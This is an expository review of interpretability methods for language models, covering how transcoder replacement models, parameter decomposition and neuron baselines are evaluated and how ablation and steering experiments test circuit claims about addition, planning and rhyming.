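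A simple model shows how these errors build up. Suppose each transcoder adds an error of size r, and each layer multiplies the deviation it receives by 1 + g. Then

new deviation = (1 + g) · old deviation + r

The 18-layer model has 17 MLP layers. With r = 0.1 and g = 0, the final deviation is 1.7 if all the errors point the same way, but only about 0.41 (0.1 · √17) if they are at right angles to one another. If the errors point the same way and g = 0.1, the deviation is about 4.05. Each transcoder's own error is 0.1 in all three cases, so reconstruction scores can't distinguish them.

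Researchers commonly use two measures to compare a replacement model's predictions with the original network's. Top-1 agreement is the share of tokens on which both models have the same most likely next token, while KL divergence compares the probabilities they give to all possible next tokens. If only two tokens are possible, and the network gives them 51 and 49 per cent while the replacement gives them 49 and 51, the top tokens differ but the KL divergence is only 0.0008. If the network gives them 90 and 10 per cent and the replacement gives them 60 and 40, the top tokens agree but the KL divergence is 0.23.

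### Why 50 per cent and 98.7 per cent are not comparable

The largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the model's top prediction 50 per cent of the time on a varied set of texts. Larger CLTs did better than smaller ones, and CLTs did better than PLTs. Ameisen and colleagues included only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence, to filter out "boring" ones.

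This selection makes the test harder, because a small error can change the top token when the second choice is almost as likely. If the network gives one token 35 per cent and another 30 per cent, raising the second one's logit by 0.16 is enough to swap them. At 90 and 5 per cent, the logit would have to rise by about 2.9. If a text had as many easy tokens as selected ones, and the CLT agreed on 95 per cent of the easy ones, its overall agreement would be about 73 per cent.

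A much higher figure comes from Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, who study how language models save facts about a user, update them and use them in answers. For Qwen3 0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters, they report a top-1 agreement of 98.7 per cent. The two tests differ in almost every respect:

| | 18-layer model | Qwen3 0.6B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-1 agreement | 50% | 98.7% |
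| Dictionary | CLT | PLTs |
| Prompts | Varied text like the training data | 50 for each of three memory tasks |
| Tokens tested | Correct predictions below 80% confidence | One per prompt, after a fixed opening for the answer |
| Reconstruction errors | Left out | Not stated |

With 150 prompts, 98.7 per cent is 148 matches. In the updating task, the next token only had to begin one of four words: ADD, UPDATE, DELETE or NONE.

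The last row of the table may matter most. Mao and colleagues keep the error terms in the local replacement models for their attribution graphs. If they also kept them for this measurement, nearly perfect agreement would follow by construction. Their average KL divergence was 0.0004, compared with 0.20 for the fine-tuned GPT-2 transcoders described earlier, which ran without error terms. Easy prompts or retained error terms could explain much of this difference.

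In the 0.6B model, removing the ten main latents for updating lowered the probability of the model's choice by 0.259 more than removing random latents did. For saving facts and for answering, the difference was close to zero. Mao and colleagues claim that the effect is absent in these two cases, and argue that the 98.7 per cent agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason.

That conclusion seems too strong, even if they did leave the errors out. A transcoder can produce the right token without having latents that isolate the relevant computation. The model also answered about a third of the questions correctly, and its latents for these tasks were spread over ten layers, so removing only ten latents may not have been enough. In the 8B model, removing 100 latents instead of ten raised the effect for saving facts from 0.224 to 0.358. A more careful conclusion would be that they detected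 no contribution within the pathway they traced.

### Three ways to run the same transcoders

Training on the network's final output can improve a replacement score without making the individual layers more faithful. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

They ran the transcoders in three ways. With clean inputs, transcoders replace all the MLPs, but each reads the residual stream recorded from the original network. With propagated errors, each reads the stream as altered by the earlier transcoders, as in the test by Ameisen and colleagues. In the third, they replace one MLP at a time and leave the others unchanged. A transcoder that reproduced its MLP exactly would do equally well in all three.

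Bushnaq and colleagues trained PLTs and CLTs to match the network's final output, some on clean inputs and others with propagated errors. They scored each by how much it raised the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token. The results for PLTs were:

| Training | Tested on clean inputs | Tested with propagated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
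| Propagated errors | 1.6 to 2.2 | 0.32 at best |

A loss increase of 0.18 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a sixth, while an increase of 2.9 lowers it to an eighteenth of its original value. CLTs showed the same pattern.

The likely reason is that the transcoders had learned to correct one another. Suppose the first MLP should add 10 to some quantity and the second should add 5, but the first transcoder adds only 9. If training rewards only the correct total, the second transcoder can learn to add 6. The total is still 15, but replacing only the second MLP with its transcoder gives 10 + 6 = 16. A researcher who studied the second transcoder's latents would be studying a correction for the first transcoder's error, and the original network makes no such correction.

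PLTs trained one layer at a time raised the loss by 0.13 to 0.19 when one replaced a single MLP, and by 0.56 to 0.99 when all four PLTs were used together. Four times the single-layer increase would be 0.52 to 0.76, so adding up the single-layer increases could account for much of the combined one.

Similar scores on the three protocols don't prove that a replacement is faithful. In the XOR experiment by Lange's group, the CLT reproduced every layer's output perfectly, so it would pass with clean inputs and with propagated errors, even though it skips the network's intermediate step.

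### Decomposing the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues developed the protocols partly to compare transcoders with their own method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). A transcoder learns a new function to imitate an MLP. VPD instead splits each of the network's weight matrices, including those in attention layers, into simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ

Each piece, called a subcomponent, outputs an amount of direction u proportional to how much of direction v its input contains. The remainder Δ makes the sum exact, and training keeps Δ small.

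For every token, a second trained network gives each subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a number m between g and 1, and penalises any change in the network's output. A subcomponent with g = 1 therefore stays at full strength, while one with g = 0 can be fully or partly turned off and the output should stay the same. Some values of m are random, and others come from a search for the combination that changes the output most. Further penalties keep the number of important subcomponents small.

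This requirement discourages lookup tables. Suppose a decomposition had one piece for each memorised sentence, and only the piece for the current sentence counted as important. Training would sometimes switch on the others, and their contributions would spoil the output. The requirement also exposes pieces that cancel out. If one piece adds 1 and another subtracts 1, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output, so VPD has to count both as important.

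VPD raised the loss by about 0.32 to 0.42 under all three protocols. The best transcoders raised it less when tested as they had been trained, but far more when the protocol changed. Bushnaq and colleagues regard VPD's somewhat higher loss as a tradeoff for faithfulness. However, if VPD's errors simply added up, replacing one layer should do less damage than replacing four, so its nearly equal scores are unexpected. The single-layer PLTs also did better than VPD when only one layer was replaced.

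VPD seems less prone to splitting than transcoders. When the researchers increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

But VPD has its own faults. Some of its subcomponents seemed to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the input pointed along v or against it, which resembles a composed latent. Its directions also varied more between seeds than those of ordinary transcoders.

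An "unimportant" subcomponent can still have an effect. The KL divergence from the original network was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging combinations, and 25 after 160 steps. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because the search can exploit random noise in circuits that the network isn't using, but they haven't settled how much robustness is enough.

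In a separate evaluation, the decomposed model had a loss of 2.84 to 3.02, depending on how the researchers set the values of m, compared with 2.71 for the original. This gap is larger than it looks, because the original had already reached those losses when its training was between 8 and 27 per cent complete. The experiments cover only one small model, and VPD's developers trained the transcoders they compared it with. VPD's advantage at equal sparsity disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the same output objective.

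### The network's own neurons as a baseline

The simplest alternative is to keep a layer's most active neurons and set the rest to zero. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders beat this method on both reconstruction and replacement. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reproduces that result on Gemma 3 4B, but finds that a small correction reverses it on one of the two measures.

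Neurons in Gemma and many other current models multiply two numbers. If g = ⟨w_gate, x⟩ and u = ⟨w_up, x⟩, a strongly active neuron has an activation of roughly g · u. Its slope with respect to the input x is then

u · w_gate + g · w_up

This vector points along w_up + w_gate when u and g are about equal, and along w_up − w_gate when u is about −g. A neuron therefore acts like two latents, one for positive activations and one for negative ones, each with its own encoder direction. The researchers treat the two signs as separate units and keep the k largest on each token, which allows a comparison with transcoders at equal L0.

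Without further training, the selected neurons had an unexplained variance above 1 on Gemma 3 4B, which is worse than always predicting the average output. The researchers then trained a linear map for each layer to correct the combined output of the selected neurons. With this correction, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than transcoders at similar L0, on this and several other models. Their unexplained variance remained higher than the transcoders'. Adding terms to the correction improved reconstruction but not KL divergence, so the researchers conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct does not affect the network's behaviour.

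The maps can change the neurons' combined output but not which neurons are active, so the selected neurons carried enough information for the better predictions. But the comparison isn't fair, because the maps were trained partly on KL divergence, while ordinary transcoders are trained only on reconstruction. The maps could also have learned to correct errors from other layers, as the transcoders trained by Bushnaq and colleagues did. Giving transcoders the same correction, then running both under the three protocols, would be a fairer test.

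Comparing Jacobians avoids this problem because it uses no trained correction. In the late layers of Gemma 3 4B, the selected neurons' Jacobians matched the full MLP's at least as well as the transcoders' did at equal L0.

### Latents that copy neurons

Many transcoder latents turn out to be close copies of neurons. The researchers count a latent as a match if its encoder and decoder directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold with those of the same neuron. Most analyses use a threshold of 0.6 or 0.7. The choice matters, as does the choice of layers:

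| Network | Matching latents, one late layer, 0.6 | Their share of activations, same layer, 0.6 | Their share of activations, later half of the network, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 5.9% | 57.9% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.9% | 63.8% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.6% | 73.7% | 43% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37.1% | 82.8% | 55% |

The first column rises partly because the larger networks have more neurons while the dictionaries stay the same size. Matching latents make up a much larger share of activations than of the dictionary because they fire far more often than other latents. Matching latents were generally less common in early layers.

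In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP's. The similarity was also about 0.3 with the matching latents alone, but only about 0.05 with the rest. This suggests that the matching latents account for most of the agreement between the two Jacobians.

The other latents aren't necessarily artifacts. A good latent for a feature in superposition would match no single neuron closely and, as Olah pointed out, should not reproduce all of the MLP's slopes. The researchers also looked for units that detect two-word phrases such as "social security". For 75.6 per cent of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the chosen transcoder latent contained the phrase. For neurons, the figure was close to zero. The latents are therefore better detectors of these phrases, but this doesn't show whether the network itself uses a unit for each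 phrase.

If neurons do as well as latents for a particular purpose, they have a clear advantage. A neuron is part of the network, so its activation needs no reconstruction and doesn't change with a dictionary's seed. But neurons can mislead. Their strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as those of latents, while their weaker ones more often mixed unrelated concepts. Keeping only the top neurons also leaves out part of the layer's output.

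A latent that matches a neuron doesn't always fire when the neuron does. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical matching latent fired about a third as often as its neuron. When the latent doesn't fire, a researcher still has to check the neuron before concluding that the network isn't using it.

### What agreement between tools supports

A finding that appears with two tools is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. For example, other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. In three transcoders, most of the latents that wrote to the relevant directions matched those neurons. Removing the matching latents' contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. This agreement is useful because the neurons came from the network rather than from a sparsity objective, and because the ablation tested their effect.

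The transcoder's initialization also affects how many of its latents match neurons. When the researchers set the initial encoder directions to those of neurons, the share of latents whose encoders resembled a neuron after training rose from 11 to 92 per cent, at a threshold of 0.5. A match is weaker evidence if the latent's encoder started as a copy of a neuron's direction.

Tools with similar objectives can also make the same mistake. Suppose each of two tools has a 0.2 probability of producing a certain false path. The probability that both produce it is 0.04 if their errors are independent, but could be close to 0.2 if the error comes from a shared preference for few active units. For instance, the SAEs and transcoders that *DifFRACT* compares have the same architecture and training setup and differ only in what they read, so both could merge features that always occur together.

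VPD differs more from a transcoder, because it divides the network's weights into parts and tests many combinations of those parts. But it also favours descriptions with few active units, and learns which units matter from a sample of text. If their graphs freeze attention, PLTs and CLTs could agree on a path and both miss the reason for an attention pattern.

When PLTs and CLTs gave different accounts of the licence text, the disagreement showed that at least one account was wrong or incomplete. Counting how many tools support each account would not settle which, because tools that share a bias could outnumber the correct one.

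## Testing circuit claims by intervening on the original network

When two dictionaries imply different accounts of a computation, researchers can often decide between them by perturbing the original network along a latent's direction. The direction comes from the dictionary, but the original network produces the effect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that the check therefore "keeps some independence from the substitute", because a replacement model that misrepresents the computation will tend to predict effects that don't appear. The degree of independence depends on how researchers perturb the network and which effects they count as confirmation.

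### Changing one latent and nothing else

The obvious way to switch off a transcoder latent is to run the transcoder with that latent at zero and pass its output to the rest of the network. But this changes two things at once, because the transcoder's output also lacks whatever is in the reconstruction error. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen avoid the problem by editing the MLP's own output y. If z is the latent's normal activation, z′ the new one and d its decoder direction, the edited output is

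y′ = y + (z′ − z) · d

Suppose y is (4.0, 2.0, 0.5), the transcoder's reconstruction is (3.8, 2.0, 0), and a latent with direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is active at 2. Switching the latent off with the formula gives (2.8, 0.4, 0.5), while running the transcoder without it gives (2.6, 0.4, 0). The results differ by the reconstruction error, (0.2, 0, 0.5). A researcher who uses the transcoder's output could mistake the effect of omitting this error for an effect of the latent. The formula leaves the network unchanged when the latent stays at its normal activation, however large the error is.

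Researchers often multiply a latent's activation z by a factor M, which adds (M − 1) · z · d to the output, where d is the latent's decoder vector. A factor of 0 removes the latent's contribution, a factor of 5 adds four more copies of it, and a factor of −1 subtracts it twice.

Preserving the error doesn't correct a mixed decoder direction, such as the "rel" latent's. The experiment shows what happens when the network loses the vector d, but the latent's label is still an interpretation.

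### Cross-layer latents and double counting

A CLT latent writes to several layers, so switching it off requires edits along several decoder directions. Suppose a latent adds 1 to the outputs of both layer 2 and layer 3, and in the original network layer 3 copies layer 2's output. Switching the latent off should lower each output by 1. If an experimenter subtracts 1 at layer 2 and lets the network continue, layer 3's output also falls by 1 because its input has changed. Subtracting the latent's contribution at layer 3 as well lowers that layer's output by 2 in total. Ameisen and colleagues warn that this double counting can become significant over many layers.

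They avoid it with constrained patching. For each layer ℓ in a chosen range, they take the MLP output from the unedited run and compute

y′(ℓ) = y(ℓ) + (z′ − z) · d(ℓ)

They fix the MLP output of each layer in the range at these values, so layer 3 in the example can't respond to the change at layer 2. Layers after the range respond as usual, except that attention patterns stay as they were in the original run.

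However, the method also blocks genuine knock-on effects within the range. If a latent reads at layer 1 and the range ends at layer 5, the edit will change the activations of some layer-3 latents, but those changes can't affect the outputs of layers 4 and 5, which are fixed. Ending the range earlier leaves out some of what the latent writes. Extending it to the last layer fixes every MLP output, so the experiment no longer tests how the network responds.

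The acronym prompt, which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG", shows the trade-off. In the graph, the "Analytics" latents act mostly through latents that promote parts of the acronym in layer 13 and later. Ameisen and colleagues therefore expected the effect of suppressing "Analytics" to level off before layer 13 and to shrink as they extended the range further.

Iterative patching instead recomputes the latents inside the range from the altered residual stream, so it includes indirect effects through those latents. But the CLT computes those effects, so a CLT that skips one of the network's steps would skip it here too. Repeated encoding and decoding also adds errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a graph's edges. A PLT avoids having to choose between the two methods, because each latent writes to one layer and the original network can compute everything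 after it.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues tested their account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=". In the graph, one path handles approximate size, with latents for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a latent for sums near 92. Another handles last digits. The "_6" and "_9" latents, for numbers ending in those digits, lead to a "_6 + _9" latent and then to latents for sums ending in 5. The two paths combine to give 95.

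The researchers set each group of latents in turn to the negative of its normal value. Inhibiting the "_6" latents suppressed the rest of the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, and the model confidently answered 98. Inhibiting the low-precision latents for either number suppressed the size path but not the last-digit path. These results are good evidence that the paths are separable, since general damage to the network would have affected both.

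The graph supports the coarse claim that the last digit will change and the approximate size will not. A more detailed explanation of the 98 is that, with the 6 gone, the network may add the 9 to itself, get 18 and output an 8. By the same reasoning, inhibiting the "_9" latents should give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but the model's answer was 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise taking "such numerology" with a grain of salt. If each inhibition had produced a random wrong digit, at least one of the two would have matched this explanation about 21 per cent of the time.

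Substituting one latent for another allows a more precise prediction than inhibition, which removes information without specifying what should replace it. Lindsey and colleagues found that the "_6 + _9" latent also fires on some academic citations. In one, volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* is cited just before the year of publication. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, gives the correct year, 1995. When they replaced the "_6 + _9" latent with one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed to 1998, as expected, because 9 + 9 ends in 8.

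This is stronger evidence than the 98 because the substituted latent determined which digit should appear, and the prompt contained no explicit sum. The lookup latent also had only a weak direct effect on the output, so most of its effect passed through later latents, which matches the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues also used substitution on a factual question. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains an intermediate group of "Texas" latents. When they suppressed this group and activated "California" latents taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The result fits the account in which the model first identifies the state and then its capital, though it leaves open how much the "California" latents promote "Sacramento" directly. Substituting some places other than US states required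 stronger activations, which may mean that those latents fit the original circuit less naturally.

### How well graphs predict effects in general

Successful case studies may be unrepresentative, so Ameisen and colleagues also ablated each latent in the graphs for 20 prompts. They measured the effect on the output as the KL divergence from the network's normal predictions. A latent's influence in the graph predicted this effect better than its direct edge to the output, and both were better predictors than its activation alone.

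For pairs of latents, they then compared the first latent's influence on the second with the change in the second after ablating the first. The edits covered the first latent's layer and the next two. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the pairs had the same order by influence as by measured effect.

That relationship is fairly strong, but it concerns the rank order of effects, not their size. It also ignores sign, because influence is calculated from absolute edge weights. If the graph showed one latent exciting another but the ablation showed strong inhibition, the pair could still count as agreement. The comparison also doesn't test whether the graph predicts which latents become active only after an ablation. Li found that such latents are common in TopK dictionaries.

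A third test made the same perturbation in the local replacement model and in the original network, with attention frozen in both, and compared the resulting changes in their activations. One layer later, the two changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two changes have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.8, their squared distance is

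1 + 1 − 2 · 0.8 = 0.4

So at this distance the local model seems to get the size of the change about right, and most of the error is in the direction of the change.

The two models diverged further in later layers. The direction of the change became gradually less accurate, and its size could become badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation is the cause. If a perturbation makes the residual stream vector longer, the original network scales it back down before later layers use it, while the local model keeps using the old scale. PLTs had a lower squared error after one layer, but the errors of the largest PLTs accumulated slightly faster over several layers.

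These results appear to conflict with the successful case studies, perhaps partly because the case studies used easier tests. Ameisen and colleagues call their validation "very coarse" because they usually perturbed several latents together and checked only the direction of the effects. A graph can pass such a test and still give poor predictions for individual latents many layers away.

### Confirmations that come almost for free

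Suppose a graph claims that latent A excites B, B excites C, and C makes token X more likely. A researcher inhibits A and finds that B falls. If attention is frozen and the MLP outputs between A and B are fixed, the change in B's input is

(z′ − z) · w

where w is the same weight that the graph used for the edge from A to B. The experiment repeats the graph's arithmetic, so it would agree even if the transcoder were a poor model of the network. Ameisen and colleagues say that the agreement is guaranteed when the edited range ends at the layer where B reads. The changes in C and X are the real test, because the original network's MLPs have to produce them.

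Even the test on X is inconclusive if A's decoder direction promotes X directly, because inhibiting A will then make X less likely whether or not B and C exist in the network. The same concern applied to steering in the last layer on the MIT licence. Some of the pairs behind the correlation of 0.72 probably also agree by construction, since the edits extended two layers beyond the ablated latent.

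The choice of layers can make an effect look stronger. For each group in the acronym study, Ameisen and colleagues reported the layer range that most suppressed the correct token. If 17 ranges each had an independent 5 per cent chance of producing a spurious effect, at least one would do so 58 per cent of the time. Neighbouring ranges aren't independent, so the real risk is lower, but a fair control would still have its layer range chosen in the same way.

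Researchers also choose which latents to perturb together as a group, called a supernode. They often need supernodes because each latent does only part of a job. For example, three latents responded to "Digital" in different cases and contexts, but only the word's initial D mattered on the acronym prompt. Grouping them makes sense, but there is no single rule for grouping latents. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes grouped them by the texts on which they fire and sometimes by their effects or their edges. Their group for Michael Jordan included a latent that fires more strongly on "synergy".

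A researcher who is free to choose which latents to group could keep adding them until the intervention works. Group size also affects comparisons between groups. The group for producing a word starting with D contained six latents, while the corresponding group for a second letter A contained only one. Inhibiting that single latent at −1 had a minor effect, and inhibiting it at −5 had a clear one. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before measuring any perturbation, so they could not keep adding latents until an intervention worked. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes grouping latents by automatic clustering, mainly to save labour. A fixed method would also leave researchers less room to choose a convenient group, though it could still produce a bad one.

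Finally, many interventions set latents to values they never take. To change the output, researchers often have to set latents to negative multiples of their normal activations instead of zero. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that they need to overcompensate because their edits capture the mechanisms only partly. But a negative value can have effects that zero does not. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(−z − 0.5), where z is the latent's activation. The unit outputs 0 when z is 1 or 0, but 0.5 when z is −1. If z is 1 on the original prompt, the unit plays no part there and ablating the latent correctly leaves it at 0, but setting z to −1 makes the unit look relevant.

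*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition that would exclude this case. Under this definition, an attribution is faithful only with respect to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance, and the model must have been trained on, or regularised for, the altered states. Ordinary networks are not trained on reversed latents, so few of the experiments above would qualify. A more practical standard for such networks is to intervene with activations that occur on real prompts and to report results outside that range separately.

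### What a stronger test would include

A stronger test of the addition circuit could use 50 new sums in which one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. Before starting, the researcher would predict that replacing "_6 + _9" with "_9 + _9" changes the last digit from 5 to 8. The researcher would also predict how far the latents for sums ending in 5 should fall, and how little those for approximate size should change. The researcher would choose the latents, layers and intervention strength using other sums, then leave them fixed. An answer ending in 2 would count as a failure, even though the last digit had changed.

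Naming the latents that an intervention should leave unchanged is as important as naming those it should change, because otherwise an intervention that disrupts everything could count as confirming the circuit claim.

Control interventions show how much of the effect is due to the chosen latents. In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026), ablating latents and paths identified with a CLT changed the output probability much more than ablating random ones. Comparison with random latents is a useful minimum test, but these are often weak or irrelevant, so almost any sensible selection would pass. A better control ablates other latents that match the chosen ones in number, layer and size of contribution.

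*DifFRACT* shows how much the control can matter. Image models often ignore an unusual colour in a prompt, for example by drawing a red stop sign when asked for a white one. The researchers suppressed a latent for red together with three companion latents, and varied only how they chose the companions. Each row below describes 240 images:

| Intervention | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|
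| None | 36.2% | 0.8% |
| Red latent only | 56.2% | 0.0% |
| Plus latents most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 0.4% |
| Plus latents that contrast most with a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 75.8% |
| Plus latents often active with the red latent | 76.7% | 21.7% |
| Plus latents from the attribution graph | 82.1% | 13.8% |

Choosing latents with the graph seems to more than double the success rate compared with no intervention, but its advantage over choosing latents that are often active together is 5.4 percentage points and not statistically significant. The graph more clearly reduced how often interventions destroyed the object. Without the matched control, readers might have credited the graph with an improvement that counting co-occurrences nearly equalled.

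Researchers can also use token position as a control. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its couplet ending in "rabbit", the graph showed the planning at the line break before the second line. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" latents and activated one for "green" at different tokens. The final word changed only when they intervened at the line break. They used the same directions each time, so the directions' general effect on the network can't explain why the result depended on position.

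Researchers should also repeat the experiment with attention free to change. If the effect persists, it doesn't depend on freezing attention. If it disappears or reverses, the frozen experiment captured only part of the network's response, and the graph can't explain the rest. Running both versions helps separate effects on the information that heads move from effects on where they attend.

Ablating latents inside a circuit tests whether they are necessary, but not whether the circuit is sufficient. To test sufficiency, researchers disable the parts of the network outside the circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this with mean ablation, which sets activations to their averages. A stricter method, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with those from other inputs that are equivalent under the explanation, which should preserve the behaviour if the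 explanation is right. The 2025 paper's circuits did not fully pass this test, even though the researchers had trained the network to be easy to interpret.

Some tests should not use the dictionary at all, because the dictionary can't have produced an effect that appears without its directions. For addition, researchers can ablate the network's own neurons, or check whether the answer stays the same when they interrupt what one layer passes to the next. The second test showed that the CLT had missed a step in the XOR network. For a named concept, researchers can train a linear probe and then ablate the direction it finds.

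### Testing a claim about planning

Hanna and Ameisen applied several of these checks to the claim that a language model plans a word before writing it. For this to count as planning, an internal representation must cause the model both to produce a particular word or concept later (forward planning) and to write a context that suits that word (backward planning).

The second condition rules out some representations that satisfy the first. After "The capital of Texas", a model might already represent "Austin", and removing that representation might prevent it from writing "Austin" later. But the next word is "is", which the model could predict without representing the capital.

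The main task uses sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The model should continue with "an" because "accountant" comes next. Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All of them usually produced "a" when it was correct, but only the largest reliably produced "an". The largest model's graphs contained latents for "accountant" that were active before the article and fed into latents promoting "an".

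The researchers chose which latents to intervene on by a rule instead of reading each graph. A latent had to be active at the last word of the prompt, and either promote the planned word directly or have that word in at least five of the ten examples that activated it most strongly. They set these latents to zero on prompts the model had answered correctly, and to five times their normal activation on prompts it had got wrong. When "an" was the right article, zeroing made it less likely and boosting made it more likely. Neither intervention had much effect when the right article was "a", perhaps because "a" is the default. As a control, they changed the same number of random latents active at the same position. Zeroing those occasionally did harm, but boosting them didn't help.

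A simpler explanation was that the "accountant" latent's decoder direction itself promotes "an", with no planning involved. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the interventions while freezing the other latents, so that only direct effects remained. The effects became much weaker, and boosting the latent did harm about as often as it helped. Most of the original effect must therefore have passed through later computation. This comparison tests indirect effects, which a direct edge can't confirm.

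The same comparison can reveal steps that the transcoders miss. Chinese nouns take different measure words, which come before the noun and work roughly like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". In ten Chinese examples, the graphs contained latents for the planned noun but often none for the specific measure word. For every pair of examples, the researchers replaced one example's planning latents with the other's. In the best case, the model switched to the expected measure word 52.2 per cent of the time. With direct effects only, the rate was about half as high. Later MLPs in the original network must therefore have helped to select the measure word, even where no transcoder latent represented that step.

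A separate experiment shows why the researchers required causal evidence. They trained probes to predict which animal a model would introduce in the next sentence of a story. The probes did fairly well in some models, with F1 scores of about 0.6 to 0.7. The researchers then replaced all the activations on the prompt's last token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The model then introduced that other animal less than 10 per cent of the time, so the activations predicted the animal but mostly did not determine it.

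On rhyming couplets, the models met only one of the conditions. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the latents for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and activated those for another rhyme. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, compared with a normal rhyming accuracy of up to 60 per cent. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed. But steered models produced the new rhyme about equally often whether they were given the new wording or the original, so the new wording did not set up the rhyme any better.

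The study provides good evidence for simple planning because it rules out several alternatives, but some of its choices are still open to the earlier objections. A factor of five may push the latents beyond their normal range, and the researchers found the strengths for the couplets, −3 and 7, by manual search. The rule for choosing latents can also miss important ones.

### When an intervention has no effect

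A latent may have contributed to an answer even if ablating it changes nothing. Suppose an output appears whenever the activations of latents A and B sum to at least 1, and both activations are 1 on the prompt. If either latent is ablated, the sum is still 1 and the output still appears, but it disappears if both are ablated. A network can also respond to an ablation by activating components that were inactive before. Ablating a single latent can therefore show that it wasn't necessary on a prompt, but not that it played no part.

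Joint interventions can expose a backup pathway or a second condition for an effect. In *DifFRACT*, the graph suggested that a latent active on the word "dog" suppresses latents for cats. Reversing this latent on dog prompts produced no cats in 36 images. The graph also contained separate latents for the dog itself, and removing only those produced a cat in one of 36 images. Intervening on both turned the dog into a cat in 36.1 per cent of images. The first result alone was therefore not enough to reject the suppression claim. However, the joint experiment also used different intervention strengths, so it doesn't completely isolate the suppressor's contribution.

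A failed intervention is also weak evidence against a circuit claim if the researcher intervened on too few of the relevant latents. Hanna and Ameisen's interventions had little effect in a Spanish version of the planning task, where the model must choose between "el" and "la", but they found few planning latents to change in these examples. The models may not have been planning, or the transcoders may have missed the relevant latents.

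The negative result for couplets is more informative. The same intervention did change the rhyme, so it reached something the network uses. But it didn't make the network prepare better for that rhyme, which is evidence against backward planning through those latents. The network could still plan through other latents, and the researchers found a few that seem to be used for planning short phrases such as "in the night".

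Checking the intermediate latents can help locate a failure. In the path from A through B and C to token X, if inhibiting A lowers B as expected but leaves C unchanged, the graph's prediction for C is wrong on this prompt. The original network might not use the connection from B to C, or another component might have compensated. If C falls but X stays equally likely, the prediction fails after C, possibly because of a backup pathway to X. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by suppressing the suspected backup together with A.

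If a strong intervention makes the output incoherent, the expected answer may disappear because the network can no longer process the text, whether or not the graph is correct. Repeating the experiment at several strengths helps. An effect that appears within the latent's normal range and grows steadily supports the proposed mechanism better than one that appears only at six times that range. If nothing happens within the normal range, the latent's individual effect on that prompt is smaller than the graph indicates, even if a more extreme value changes the answer.
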